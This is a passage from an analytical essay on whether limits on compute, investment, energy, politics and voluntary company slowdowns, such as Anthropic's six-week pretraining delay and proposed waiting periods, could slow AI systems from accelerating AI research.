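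This forecast and the trend in computing capacity seem unlikely to both hold until 2030. Five years of 3.3-fold growth would multiply capacity almost 400 times. The agency expects AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the extra electricity. Even if AI used only a tenth of data centres' electricity in 2025, its electricity use would grow about ninefold by 2030. Chips would then have to do more than 40 times as much computation per unit of electricity. Unless chips improve that quickly, either computing capacity will grow more slowly or the forecast is too low.

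Shortages like these slow the loop but don't have to end it. When memory is scarce, its price rises, which gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories. But factories take years to build, so new ones can't relieve a shortage during a burst of software progress that lasts months. Even so, a chip shortage might not stop such a burst. In Burtsev's model, physical infrastructure can limit how much AI people can deploy without directly changing whether improvements in AI research amplify themselves.

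### When investment takes too much of output

Investment in AI can't keep tripling every year for long, because it would soon take up the whole economy, or "run out of GDP", as Cunningham and colleagues put it. Suppose AI investment starts at 1 percent of output and the economy grows by 2 percent a year. If investment triples every year, it would pass 10 percent of output after just over two years and exceed all output after about 4.3 years. Even if the economy grew by 10 percent a year, investment would exceed all output only four months later.

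Investors would stop well before that point. Once AI's share of output stops rising, investment can grow only as fast as the economy. Chips have recently provided about 35 percent more computation per dollar each year. At that rate, with 2 percent economic growth, the computing power that companies buy would rise by about 38 percent a year, which is still rapid but much slower than today's growth.

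AI might make the economy grow much faster, but for investment to keep tripling at a constant share of output, the whole economy would have to triple every year too. This is a strong reason to expect spending growth to slow within a few years, but a weaker reason to expect AI progress to slow, because better software could make up for slower growth in chips. Whether progress slows will depend largely on whether AI takes over most research before spending growth slows.

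### Is there a counterpart to falling fertility?

The nearest counterpart in AI to parents choosing smaller families would be companies choosing to use their chips for customers instead of research.

Better models have two opposing effects on how many chips a company keeps for research. They bring in revenue, which buys more chips. They also raise the price customers will pay for chip time, so the company gives up more revenue for each chip it keeps. Rising wages for women had the same two effects on the choice to have children.

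The shift towards customers would have to be drastic to stop research compute from growing. If a company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the share going to research would have to fall by 70 percent every year to keep research compute constant. A smaller shift would slow that growth only mildly. If the share fell by 30 percent a year, research compute would still grow 2.3-fold a year.

A company could run a huge AI research workforce on a small share of its chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. If the company used nine tenths of its chips to serve customers, the rest could still run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. The AI researchers would also need chips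 for their experiments.

The best public evidence on how companies use their research chips is OpenAI's report that the share used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, this one must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate. The figure shows that OpenAI was rapidly shifting research compute towards running AI systems, but not whether research as a whole was gaining chips from customer use or losing chips to it.

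The figure also complicates Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that r is about 1. They note that OpenAI's report implies research effort has grown much faster than they assumed. If it has, and efficiency hasn't sped up to match, r is below 1.

Competition makes AI companies less likely to cut back on research than parents were to have fewer children. A company that neglects research may lose customers to a rival with a better model, while parents lost nothing if their neighbours had more children. Using chips to serve customers does take them away from research, but the revenue can buy more chips later. The comparison with births would be closer if research stopped being profitable, or if so few companies remained that none of them had to hurry.

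### Political resistance

As the AI industry grows, it provokes political opposition that can slow its growth. Some of this opposition comes from people who live near data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Over three years, developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

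That is a large sum, but OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. Developers can also build elsewhere, much as English clothmakers left the guild towns. Local opposition would matter more if it spread to most of the places that have spare electricity.

National governments can affect every site at once. Cunningham and colleagues think the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, is a reason to take political barriers more seriously, because the administration had previously left the industry alone. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

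Taking a model off the market weakens the feedback loop of AI improving AI by reducing the revenue that pays for compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow the growth of revenue, and therefore of compute. But a company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it for research, and would have more chips free to do so. A rule meant to slow the loop therefore has to cover what companies do internally.

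Some proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones, none of which was law in early December. Each would let the government block dangerous models. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At recent rates, the world would have six times as much AI computing capacity by then, and training would be five times as efficient. Political resistance may keep growing as AI does but still come too late to affect an explosion that lasts less than a year.

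### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

Companies can also slow down voluntarily. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and to protect it better against theft.

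The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low.

The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they discover. If efficiency triples every year, a run that starts six weeks later is about 13 percent more efficient. The chips intended for the run may also be free for experiments in the meantime.

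Research loses the extra help that the new model would have given. Suppose researchers would work 6 percent faster with the new model than with the old one. In 42 days without it, they do what would have taken 39.6 days with it, so they lose about 2.4 days. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but this simplified example shows how going weeks without a new model can set research back by only days.

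The same calculation gives a longer delay under other assumptions. If the new model would have doubled the pace of research, going without it for six weeks would set research back three weeks. If the postponed run itself produced the dangerous capabilities, they could arrive nearly six weeks late. The estimate covers only the pause in pretraining. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment, which slows capability research more directly.

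As an experiment, Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows estimates from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock (2026), who used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people.

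| Measure | What it postpones | Delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pretraining run, six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
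| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A repeated wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself, because each model gets less help from its predecessor and the lost time adds up. Gould and Bostock explain that it adds up slowly because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. One harsh critic of the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

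In calculating the figures for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. But Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

### Whether brakes can hold among rivals

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why six weeks is a substantial delay. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company slows down alone for longer than its lead, a competitor will overtake it.

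Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

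Some people in the AI industry support slowing down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI has said that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading, though this is weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay that made the company lose its lead.

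Companies that are willing to slow down also need to be able to check on each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns need to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, and that ad hoc decisions by individual companies don't meet that standard.

Burtsev points to another difficulty that would remain even if every company obeyed the rules. Companies learn from each other's publications and software and hire each other's staff. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies passes on 0.7 of its effect to that company's next models and 0.4 to its rival's. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but if both make equal gains, the next gains at each are 1.1 times as large. A limit that keeps each company below the threshold might therefore not keep the field below it. Secrecy would weaken the link between companies but make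 it harder to verify that they were slowing down.

Limits on chips and power have an advantage over promises because they can affect every rival at once. Lifland prefers capping the compute that companies use for AI research to blocking models above certain capability thresholds. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count chips than to judge how dangerous a model is. But a fixed cap would get weaker as software improved. If efficiency gains let companies run three times as many AI researchers on the same chips each year, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep the number of AI researchers constant.
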